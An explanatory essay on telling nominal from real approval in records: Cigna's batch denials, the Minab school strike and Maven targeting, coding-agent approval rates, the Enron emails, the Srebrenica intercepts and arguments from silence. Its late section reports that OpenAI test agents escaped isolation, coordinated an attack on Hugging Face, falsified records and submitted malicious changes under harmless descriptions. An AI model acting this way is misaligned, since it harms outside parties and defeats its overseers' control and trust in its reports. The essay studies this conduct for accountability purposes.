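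According to company records that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

The average shows that the doctors can't have examined the patient's records in the great majority of cases, though it can't show that every denial went unread. A doctor who opened one file in ten thousand and studied it for ten minutes would add only 0.06 seconds to the average. Many of these denials fail the tests of both time and information, since the doctors didn't open the files and it is doubtful whether the individual claims reached them in any useful sense. The power to refuse matters less here, because a doctor might well have been free to pull a claim out of the batch but had no way of knowing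 which one to pull.

Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they came after treatment. This defence is strongest if the matching rule was medically sound, since a doctor would then have had little to add. But in that case the people who wrote the list of procedures and diagnoses made the decision, not the person named on the denial letter. This matters legally because state rules and insurance plans often call for a doctor to judge whether treatment was medically necessary.

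In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

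Many people handled the target before the missile strike on an Iranian school, and no public document shows who approved the target. The Pentagon has been investigating since March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom) would lead the inquiry (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Centcom runs American operations in the Middle East and carried out the strike. The Pentagon had not published its report by 23 October 2026, so most of what follows depends on anonymous sources.

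| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Planners used outdated intelligence on the site | Unnamed people briefed on the preliminary findings |
| Software recommended the site for the first day's attacks | Unnamed people involved in the internal inquiry |
| Senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old data | Three unnamed people who spoke to CNN |
| The software was not at fault | A spokesperson for Palantir, its maker |
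| A human made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired general, giving his own view |

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2016 show the school fenced off from the base, with its own entrance. By 2018 a football pitch and playground markings were visible from above. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database planners use for targeting, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carried an early CNN report, Centcom created the strike coordinates from outdated information the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied.

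The fullest account of the next steps is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. "Kill chain" is the military's name for the stages between finding a target and striking it. These have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders, now comes after the first intelligence inputs and before the later reviews. Someone entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

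In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each target serves the aims of the operation. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. That figure covers only the preparation of lists, and nobody has published how long a commander or a lawyer spent on the school. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but we can infer little from that rate about how long each approval took, because the approvals came earlier and an unknown number of people shared the work. The evidence of haste is therefore weaker than the 1.2-second figure at Cigna, though the officials did say that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets.

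#### Warnings and approvals

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. According to Straight Arrow News, three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds, citing the same report, that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left many fixed sites unchecked.

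The warnings seem to have reached people who could have held the targets back while somebody checked. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, also drawing on CNN, describes messages to senior officials saying that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

Even on this account, a commander could have known that a record was old without knowing the most important fact, that it described a school. According to one of CNN's sources, the analyst's note about the compound never reached the main targeting database or the people who made the decisions. CNN's account, as others relay it, also leaves open whether the commanders saw a warning attached to the Minab record or a general warning about many records. If a commander approved a long list after a general warning, they made a real decision to accept the risk of old data, but only a nominal one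 about this building. A warning on the Minab record itself would make it much harder to call the approval nominal, because someone would have had this particular site in front of them and a reason to doubt it.

No report gives the names or exact ranks of the commanders involved, and it isn't certain what they thought they were approving. In March one person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was on file as a factory and was an approved target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two. Later accounts from inside the inquiry agree that the site was on file as an IRGC facility, which could include a factory or a depot. The discrepancy will remain until someone publishes the target record.

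The Pentagon had specialists in reducing harm to civilians, who could map the people and buildings around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Hegseth had cut their numbers by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site, the officials told Bloomberg, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

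#### The human final decision

Petraeus said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting and that he believed a person had made the final call. He is probably right. Bloomberg described Maven as part of a human decision process and did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. But a final human approval doesn't settle the questions about time, information and notice, or show what the person considered.

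Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, noted that investigators were reportedly considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system, or both, and that officials had called an AI error unlikely. The people who later spoke to Bloomberg blamed, among other things, excessive reliance on AI. These accounts can both be right, because Maven may have worked as designed while its users thought it performed a check that it did not. Some Centcom staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it.

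A misunderstanding like this can leave a target with many approvals and no verification. The analyst who supplies an old classification may expect later reviewers to test it, while the reviewers may take the software's recommendation as a sign that it has already been tested. Each of them could honestly say that the target went through a process with several human checks. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that, after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence for factors that should disqualify a target. The same person said the function had already caught some anomalies.

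#### The unpublished report

*The New York Times* reported on 11 March that the inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. According to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers have told some Pentagon staff that they intend to hold the report until at least after the midterms. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce.

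The House Armed Services Committee has put a clause in its annual defence bill requiring the Pentagon to give it the final report within 30 days of completion. The deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the work is unfinished. The Senate's draft bill is also meant to force the report's release, and negotiators have not yet agreed on a final text.

The UN mission reached its conclusions without waiting for the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission's report concluded that American forces had not done all they could to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That judgment concerns the attackers' duty to verify the target, so it can stand whether the approval was nominal or a commander weighed the warning and went ahead.

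### Approval rates for coding agents

Almost no data about the disastrous approval at Minab is public. For coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, there are statistics on very large numbers of approvals, though little about any single one. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these prompts and warned that people who get so many stop paying close attention to what they approve.

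Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the difference may come from the kind of person who keeps using the tool. When all actions are approved automatically, there is no individual human approval to examine, and the relevant decision is the one to turn on automatic approval.

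In the same study, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5% (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), which is some evidence that experienced users don't simply stop caring. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That explanation is reasonable, and watching may be the better form of oversight for many tasks. But it works poorly for an action that takes a second and can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

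A high approval rate is weak evidence of nominal approval, because most requests may be sound. An agent that asks to run a test or list the files in a folder ought to get a yes nearly every time. Some arithmetic shows how little the rate reveals. Let *u* be the share of requests that are unsound, *g* the share of sound requests that the user approves, and *b* the share of unsound ones that the user approves. The overall approval rate is then

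*A* = (1 − *u*)*g* + *ub*.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user catches unsound requests. Suppose that 2% of requests are unsound. A user who refuses all of them and approves 94.9% of the sound requests has an approval rate of 93%. So does a user who approves all the unsound requests and 92.9% of the sound ones. Looking at the refusals doesn't help much either, since people often refuse a harmless step because they would rather do it another way.

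A useful measure is *b*, the share of unsound requests that get approved. Measuring it requires knowing which requests were unsound, either by planting some or by having experts review a sample afterwards. Anthropic tested the software classifier that approves actions in auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the classifier let 17% through. The same test on human approvers would give far better evidence about nominal approval than the 93% figure does.

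Timing helps show whether an individual approval was a real decision, as it did at Cigna. If a user approves a 300-line change half a second after it appears, they haven't read it. A gap of four minutes is harder to interpret, because the user may have studied the change or stepped away.

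## Rebuilding a chain of command from messages

When an approval entry is missing or can't be trusted, an investigator can turn to the message traffic, which is all the cables, calls, emails, chats or agent messages that passed around the action. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Collect the messages and check that they are genuine.
2. Find out who is behind each name, number and account.
3. Fix a timeline.
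4. Build a network of who was in contact with whom.
5. Mark the requests, orders, permissions and reports back.
6. Check the result against sources that don't depend on the messages.

The order of the steps matters because mistakes carry forward. If an investigator attributes the director's account to the wrong person in step 2, that person will appear at the top of the chain in every later step.

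### From raw messages to a chain

An investigator collecting messages first asks who chose them. A company that searches its chats for the word "delete" will miss a director's message saying "go ahead with the thing we discussed". To check that a message is genuine, the investigator can compare the sender's copy with the recipient's, or either copy with the server's log. In the invented database case, the phone company's bill would show that the director called the engineer, but not what they said.

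*Investigating War Crimes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, calls typing errors the most common source of bad information about security forces. One extra keystroke turns the 11th Battalion into the 111th, and such errors have inflated estimates of some countries' forces by 25% to 100%. The guide recommends keeping a running list of abbreviations. It is also useful to keep a list of aliases with the evidence for each match, so that someone else can challenge it.

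Clocks differ, so treating each time as a range is safer. Suppose the phone bill lists a call from the director at 02:12 and the approval log records the engineer's click at 02:14. If either clock could be three minutes out, the call may have come after the click, in which case it can't have prompted the approval.

GIJN's guide advises mapping the formal hierarchy first, then looking for any informal chain beside it. For example, a battalion commander may officially answer only to a brigade but also take orders from a powerful local politician. The guide also warns against overlooking middle managers. A report that a battalion "under the 82nd Division" committed a crime can be accurate but leave out the brigade commander in between, who may have given the order or passed it on.

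The investigator then reads the messages and marks what each one does:

| Kind of message | Invented example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Can we delete the customers database?" | The sender thinks the recipient can allow it or help |
| Order | "Delete it tonight" | The sender claims authority over the recipient |
| Permission | "Fine by me" | The sender has been asked, or expects people to ask |
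| Report back | "Done, it's gone" | The sender thinks the recipient should know the result |

Short replies are hard to classify. State Department clearance pages distinguish "ok" from "info", but in an ordinary chat "ok" can mean "I agree", "I've seen this" or "go ahead".

Evidence that an order was transmitted and that a subordinate reported back can decide a case, as it did in the trial of Ildephonse Nizeyimana, a Rwandan army officer whom an international tribunal convicted of genocide. In 2014 the appeal judges upheld the finding that he had authorised the killing of Rose Gicanda. According to the Case Matrix Network, which sorts international rulings by the points a prosecutor must prove, there was evidence that he had ordered two men to take action about her, that the soldiers who abducted her had communicated by radio, and that one of the two men had reported back to him, "Mission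 accomplished."

The appeal judges reversed Nizeyimana's conviction for the death of Pierre Claver Karenzi, whom a soldier killed at a roadblock. Nizeyimana had ordered killings at another roadblock nearby, and the trial judges had inferred that his instructions must have reached the soldier too. The appeal judges found no direct or circumstantial evidence that they had. The soldier could have acted on the orders of a superior who was present, or on his own initiative. These possibilities ruled out the inference, because a criminal court requires an inferred order to be the only reasonable explanation.

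### What contacts alone can show

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who contacted whom, when and how often, without using what was said. It is useful because phone bills and calendars often survive when no record of the conversation does. For example, a calendar entry shows a CIA contact with the White House in the week before General Schneider's kidnapping.

In an invented example, a deputy gives 20 go-aheads over several months, all in the deputy's own name. An investigator suspects that a director was clearing them. Call and chat logs show that the two were in contact during the half-hour before 12 of the 20.

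Whether 12 is a lot depends on how often they were in contact anyway. The investigator divides the working time into half-hours and finds that 20% of them contain a contact between the two. If the go-aheads had nothing to do with the contacts, about 20 × 0.2 = 4 of them would follow a contact by luck. The chance of 12 or more, treating the 20 windows as independent, is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(20−*k*), summed from *k* = 12 to 20, ≈ 0.0001,

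or about once in 10,000 cases. That is the chance of seeing so many matches if the contacts and go-aheads are unrelated. It isn't the chance that they are unrelated, which also depends on what else the investigator knows.

An investigator can also roughly estimate how often the deputy consulted the director. Let *c* be the share of go-aheads that the deputy discussed with the director in the half-hour before. The rest would still follow a contact 20% of the time by chance, so *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*) = 0.6, which gives *c* = 0.5. By this estimate, the deputy discussed about ten of the go-aheads with the director, and two of the 12 matches are coincidences, but an investigator can't tell from the logs which two.

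The assumption of independence is weak because people send more messages of every kind on busy afternoons. Suppose a third of the half-hours are busy, and half of the busy ones contain a contact, but only 5% of the quiet ones do. The overall rate is still 20%. But if the deputy gives every go-ahead in a busy period, chance alone would produce about ten matches, and 12 or more about a quarter of the time. It would be better to compare each go-ahead with half-hours at the same time on similar days when the deputy approved nothing.

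Searching widely also produces false alarms. An investigator who checks 200 pairs of employees with five window lengths runs 1,000 tests. Even if none of the employees consulted each other, the chance that at least one test gives a one-in-10,000 result could be nearly 10%.

If the pattern passes both checks, it is good evidence that the deputy consulted the director, but poor evidence that the director approved anything. The same 12 contacts would appear if the deputy had already decided and was informing the director, if the deputy was asking for facts, or if the director kept replying "that's your decision". A new request might also reach both of them and prompt the call and the go-ahead separately.

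Other patterns in the logs could help distinguish these explanations. If requests piled up whenever the director was on leave and the deputy released them on the director's return, the deputy was probably treating the director's clearance as necessary. The eight go-aheads with no logged contact beforehand suggest otherwise, unless the two also spoke in person. A single "fine by me" message would be stronger evidence than the whole calculation, at least for the action it refers to.

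### Rank in the Enron emails

Researchers have tested how well message traffic reveals who is senior to whom. Much of this work used emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator published the emails after its investigation. They come from the mailboxes of about 150 people, many of them senior managers.

In *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy* (2012), Agarwal and colleagues assembled the true reporting lines of 1,518 employees to check predictions against. From these they derived 13,724 pairs in which one person ranked above the other, directly or through intermediate managers. Their simplest method ignored the text of the emails and guessed that the superior in each pair was the person who exchanged email with more people. This was right for about 84% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

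In *Phrases That Signal Workplace Hierarchy* (2012), Gilbert instead trained a classifier on phrases in Enron emails to predict whether the recipient outranked the sender. It was right about 70% of the time. "Thought you would" suggested a message going up the hierarchy, and "let's discuss" suggested one going down or sideways. The two accuracy figures come from different tests, so they don't by themselves show that counting contacts works better than analyzing the text. But Agarwal and colleagues argued that any method based on the text of emails between two people has a low upper limit on its accuracy, because most pairs in the hierarchy never wrote to each other in the surviving mail.

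Both results are now mainly of historical interest, and neither would be strong evidence in an inquiry. A chain of five people has four links, so if each link were right 84% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about half the time. The contact counts also depend on whose mail survives. An employee whose full mailbox is in the collection will seem to know more people than one who appears only in other people's mailboxes, and at Enron the full mailboxes belonged disproportionately to senior staff.

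Rank also doesn't establish approval, because the most senior person in a network may know nothing about a particular act. People used to read messages by hand to find the actual requests and orders. Language models can now do this for large volumes of messages, and investigators relied on them in 2026 to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's agents.

### How operators recorded the Srebrenica calls

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, and executed thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The Yugoslavia tribunal in The Hague (ICTY) put the number at probably 7,000 to 8,000. In 2000 it began the trial of General Radislav Krstić, who had been chief of staff of the army's Drina Corps and became its commander in July 1995. The central question was what part he had played. The prosecution based key elements of its case on telephone and radio conversations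 that the Bosnian government's army had intercepted.

An operator who testified as Witness CC described how he transcribed intercepted conversations, in a hearing published by the ICTY (2000). He worked at a listening post on a mountain, where the equipment scanned the frequencies. When it picked up a conversation, he recorded it on tape, played it back and wrote it in a notebook with the frequency and time. If the speakers introduced themselves, he noted their names or ranks. Otherwise he labelled them X and Y. If a word was inaudible, he rewound the tape, sometimes 20 or 30 times, and colleagues listened too. If they still couldn't make it out, he wrote three dots. His commander then typed the conversation into a computer for the division.

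One of his entries, from 16:02 on 13 July, records X telling Y that more than 1,500 people had gathered at a stadium in Kasaba. The entry is evidence of a mass detention, but it barely helps identify who ordered it because neither speaker gave a name.

Other calls allowed investigators to match extension numbers to people. Both sides agreed that "Zlatar" was the code name for Drina Corps headquarters. In a call at 09:54 one morning, another general told Colonel Ljubiša Beara to contact "Zlatar 385" about help Beara wanted. A few minutes later, an operator intercepted Beara asking Krstić for the same help. In a third call, on 18 July, Krstić asked for a colleague to be put through to extension 385 and then spoke to him. The judges concluded that 385 was Krstić's extension. This evidence is much stronger than what one operator heard on a single call, because the three calls are consistent with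 each other.

Operators identified speakers in different ways. At Krstić's trial, one said he had listened to Bosnian Serb officers for almost two years before July 1995 and knew their voices well. Detektor's *Karadzic Interception of Indictee* (2012) reports that an operator at the later trial of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, said he and his colleagues identified speakers when they introduced themselves and that nobody had asked them to recognise voices. For each name in a transcript, an investigator therefore needs to know whether the speaker gave it or the operator recognised the voice.

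### The attack on the notebooks

Most calls had no surviving tape, which was both a difficulty for the defence and its best argument. Witnesses said the unit was short of cassettes and recorded over them once someone had written the conversation down, according to *General Krstic Trial* (2000) by IWPR, a news service that covered the tribunal. IWPR said the unit was mostly radio amateurs and former soldiers with some signals training. Prosecutors did obtain some recordings. A prosecution witness at a later trial told the ICTY that they received about 550 transcribed conversations in March 1998, and 135 notebooks and 32 reels of tape a month later.

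Cross-examination of Witness CC showed how informal the system was. His 15 days of training had not covered how to preserve records. He had no written instructions on how to intercept messages or whom to give them to, and shifts were handed over orally. He said he sometimes wrote conversations on loose paper first and then copied them into the notebook in order of importance, so a call from 09:15 might come before one from 08:15.

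Operators didn't date every conversation. According to the trial judgment, investigators could usually work out a date by finding the last one written before the conversation and following the times forward until a new day began. If the entries are out of order, this method can fail, because a jump back from 09:15 to 08:15 might mean a new day or only a less important call written down later. The risk is limited when an entry falls between two dated headings, as two of Witness CC's calls did, between 15 July and 16 July. His commander had also told him that the order didn't matter as long as the day and time were right.

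Even the judgment is inconsistent about dates. One passage puts Beara's request to Krstić on 14 July, and another cites the same exhibit as evidence of how many prisoners the Bosnian Serb army held on 15 July.

Lawyers kept questioning the notes in later trials. One operator, whose testimony appears in an ICTY transcript, marked doubtful words with a question mark. He said that typists were not supposed to change anything without an operator's approval, but that he couldn't know whether an operator or a typist had added words. Another told the ICTY that a page seemed to carry the wrong unit's marking because the previous shift had made a mistake. Tired people working round the clock could be expected to make such errors. A forger might have produced tidier notebooks, but a careful one would add mistakes, so the errors are only weak evidence that the notes are genuine.

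### How the judges tested the intercepts

The prosecutor Mark Harmon argued that the operators in 1995 were writing for their own army, whose plans and soldiers' lives depended on accurate notes, and had no thought of a trial. The judges overruled the defence and admitted the notebooks and transcripts, according to IWPR. Harmon's argument gives good reason to believe that the operators tried to write down what they heard. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that someone altered the material before prosecutors received it nearly three years later, since the Bosnian government had been a party to the war.

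Comparing independent copies is a better answer to that suspicion. Sometimes operators at different posts had intercepted the same conversation, and the judges in Krstić's case took this as support for the authenticity of the transcripts. The Leiden Guidelines' *Intercepts*, a digest of international rulings on such evidence, shows how later judges extended the approach:

- In *Blagojević and Jokić*, the judges did not insist on the original recordings, because there was so much supporting testimony and documentary evidence.
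- In *Popović*, they admitted intercepts although some handwritten versions differed from the typed ones.
- In *Tolimir*, they accepted that tampering was theoretically possible but found that the weight of other evidence established the intercepts as reliable.
- In *Mladić*, they admitted calls that were cryptic when read singly, because together they formed a chronological record and showed a network of people exchanging information.

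The *Mladić* approach makes it possible to reconstruct a chain of command from messages, but it can also mislead. A reader who already believes in a conspiracy can fit almost any cryptic call into it. The judges guarded against this to some extent by separating the decision to admit a call as evidence from the question of how much it proved, which would depend on further context, for example from a witness who had taken part in the call.

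When two operators transcribe the same call, their agreement confirms only what was said, because both would also record a lie accurately. A witness at Mladić's trial said that Bosnian Serb officers assumed the enemy was monitoring them, according to Detektor's *Intercepted Discussions Mention Srebrenica Killings Says Prosecution* (2015). The officers therefore had a reason to speak in code or to mislead, but they still used open lines because their secure systems were much slower and did not always work.

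This is why evidence from outside the intercepts matters. In a call at 17:30 on 13 July, a speaker put the number of captured men at about 6,000. Around 14 July, a Bosnian Serb colonel gave a Dutch UN officer the same figure. Between 1996 and 2000, investigators exhumed 21 graves and found at least 448 blindfolds and 423 ligatures, which are hard to reconcile with deaths in combat. The graves confirm mass executions, but they can't show who ordered them.

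### What one call proved about Krstić

The conversation between Beara and Krstić was among the prosecution's most important exhibits. According to IWPR, Beara urgently asked for 15 to 30 men for a job he didn't describe. Krstić replied that he had none to spare and warned that the line was not secure. Beara said he still had 3,500 "parcels" to distribute and no other solution. Krstić answered, "I will see what I can do."

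The prosecution said that "parcel" meant a prisoner and "distribute" meant kill. In another call, Beara said he had problems with "men", then corrected himself to "parcels". A Bosnian Serb brigade commander's written report of 18 July also supported this reading. He complained that someone had brought 3,000 men of military age into his area and put them in schools. He was on Krstić's side and had no reason to help the Bosnian army's interpretation. The judges used both the call and the report to estimate how many prisoners were still alive on 15 July.

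In the earlier table's terms, the conversation contains a request and a vague promise, but no order, clear permission or report back. IWPR noted at the time that the prosecution had no evidence that Krstić had sent the men. If one accepts the meaning of the code, the call is strong evidence that he knew something was happening to thousands of prisoners, but much weaker evidence that he had approved it.

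The hierarchy is also easy to get wrong. The judgment identifies Beara as head of security on the army's Main Staff, which commanded Krstić's Drina Corps, so on the formal chart his request came from a higher headquarters. But Beara was a colonel pleading with a general, and the prosecution called him Krstić's subordinate, according to IWPR. A program that inferred the chain of command from deferential phrases would probably have put Krstić above him.

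Prosecutors later produced a tape that seemed to contain the missing order, in which Krstić appears to tell a major to "kill them all". The defence disputed it. IWPR's *Srebrenica Trial* describes how the prosecution called a speech expert and then found a second recording of the same conversation, dated 2 August 1995, from a different listening post. There was still a dispute about when prosecutors had obtained the recordings and why they had not presented them earlier. According to IWPR, the judges said the tape was not part of the record on which they decided the case. Even a genuine order from August would not have shown who ordered the mass executions in mid-July.

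In August 2001 the judges convicted Krstić of genocide and other crimes and sentenced him to 46 years. IWPR records that in 2004 the appeal judges reduced his part in the genocide to aiding and abetting. Prosecutors were still using the intercepts years later, in the trial of General Zdravko Tolimir. IWPR's *Court Hears of VRS Intercepts* (2010) describes how they called a former intelligence commander to confirm again that the intercepts were authentic.

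### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators faced a similar task in 2026, with AI agents instead of officers. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents coordinated. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

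The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their main sources were a copy of the message board, in which they identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and written reasoning. No one at Srebrenica left anything like these transcripts. For a comparable record, the tribunal would have needed a diary from nearly every officer on the line, although an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts.

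For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find the most active attackers and miss agents that only read the board. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set.

To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had small gaps, so the recorded actions covered a bit over 90%. Agents had also falsified parts of some records, and the investigators couldn't rule out having missed other falsifications.

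As with the notebooks, the investigators had to check names and times carefully. At first they were unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one agent, and they mistook "PHASEONE" for a project stage when it was part of an agent's name. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its writer. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so they estimated them and tested the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

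#### Who led the agents

An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help with a task it couldn't solve. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived, and the first agent handed over its notes. Wijk and colleagues call this successor PHASEONE[big], with part of its name removed at OpenAI's request. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

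The investigators estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent around 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face dominated the board. Other agents coordinated most of the attack. Someone who added up the assignments for the whole week would put PHASEONE[big] at the top of the network and might wrongly conclude that it had ordered the attack.

Many agents seem to have joined without being ordered to. The investigators had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons, allowing more than one. It gave an assignment from another agent or a division of labour as a reason for 25 agents, and an interest in how the test was scored for 97. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the agents had coordinators but not a military-style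 chain of command, since most of those that joined had their own reason to attack.

Agents on the board developed their own forms of clearance, with words such as HOLD and VETO. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset and asked the others to approve or veto this. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent seems to have complied. No human had given the second agent the power to refuse, but its veto worked because the first agent treated its consent as necessary.

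Silence could also count as consent. In one team, a file belonging to agent B disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over, in effect approving the replacement after the fact. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier proposal and went ahead when none came. An investigator who found only "no veto" in the log might call that approval, although the other agents had hardly any chance to refuse.

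Agents could also mistake one another's identity. On 13 July, one admitted it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that two messages come from the holder of the same secret key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

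#### Language models as readers

The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

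The readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One did not say explicitly that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious changes to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. A second reader, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because the agent had approval from the board. That approval came only from other agents, so the second reader had mistaken the board's chain of command for one with real authority.

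The readers also had an unusual conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model as they were. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of a reader lying to them but weren't confident that they would have caught one. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

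These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The finding that one agent handed its work to another is based on messages and reasoning that the investigators quote directly. The percentages for assignments and motives depend on automated labels, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

The investigators had few ways to check the evidence against sources outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. Almost everything else came from OpenAI, which also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not accept payment, but they acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite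 outsiders influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting. The agreed questions concerned the agents' behaviour, so the reconstruction does not cover the OpenAI staff who decided how to run the test.

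## What a missing record proves

The reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues names no OpenAI manager who approved the hacking test, but that does not prove that no manager approved it. People often infer that a superior did not approve an action because no record shows the approval. Historians and philosophers call this an argument from silence.

John Lange's *The Argument from Silence* (1966) sets two main conditions for treating a document's omission of an event as evidence that the event didn't happen. The author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and must have been unlikely to overlook this one. The log in the invented database case roughly meets both conditions for clicks on "approve", but neither for phone calls. Timothy McGrew's paper of the same title (2014), which *Religion and Arguments from Silence* cites alongside Lange's, analyses the argument with probabilities.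 Probabilities suit approval records better than Lange's conditions do, because most of these records are incomplete but still useful.

### Silence as a probability

Let *p* be the probability that the superior cleared the action, as judged before anyone looks for a record. Let *r* be the chance that a clearance, if given, would leave a record that survives for the investigator to find. If nobody creates false records, then

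*P*(clearance, given silence) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

The numerator is the chance that the superior gave clearance and left no record. The denominator is the chance of finding no record, since a record exists only when someone gave clearance (*p*) and it left a trace (*r*).

A missing record is stronger evidence against clearance when clearances are recorded more reliably. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2. Out of 100 similar actions, the superior cleared 50, and 10 of those clearances left a record. If an investigator finds no record, the action is one of the other 90. Of those, 40 were cleared, so the probability of clearance is 44%. If *r* is 0.95, only 2.5 clearances on average go unrecorded, compared with 50 actions that were never cleared, and the probability falls to 5%.

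The table gives the probability of clearance after an investigator has found no record.

| Starting probability *p* | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 5% |
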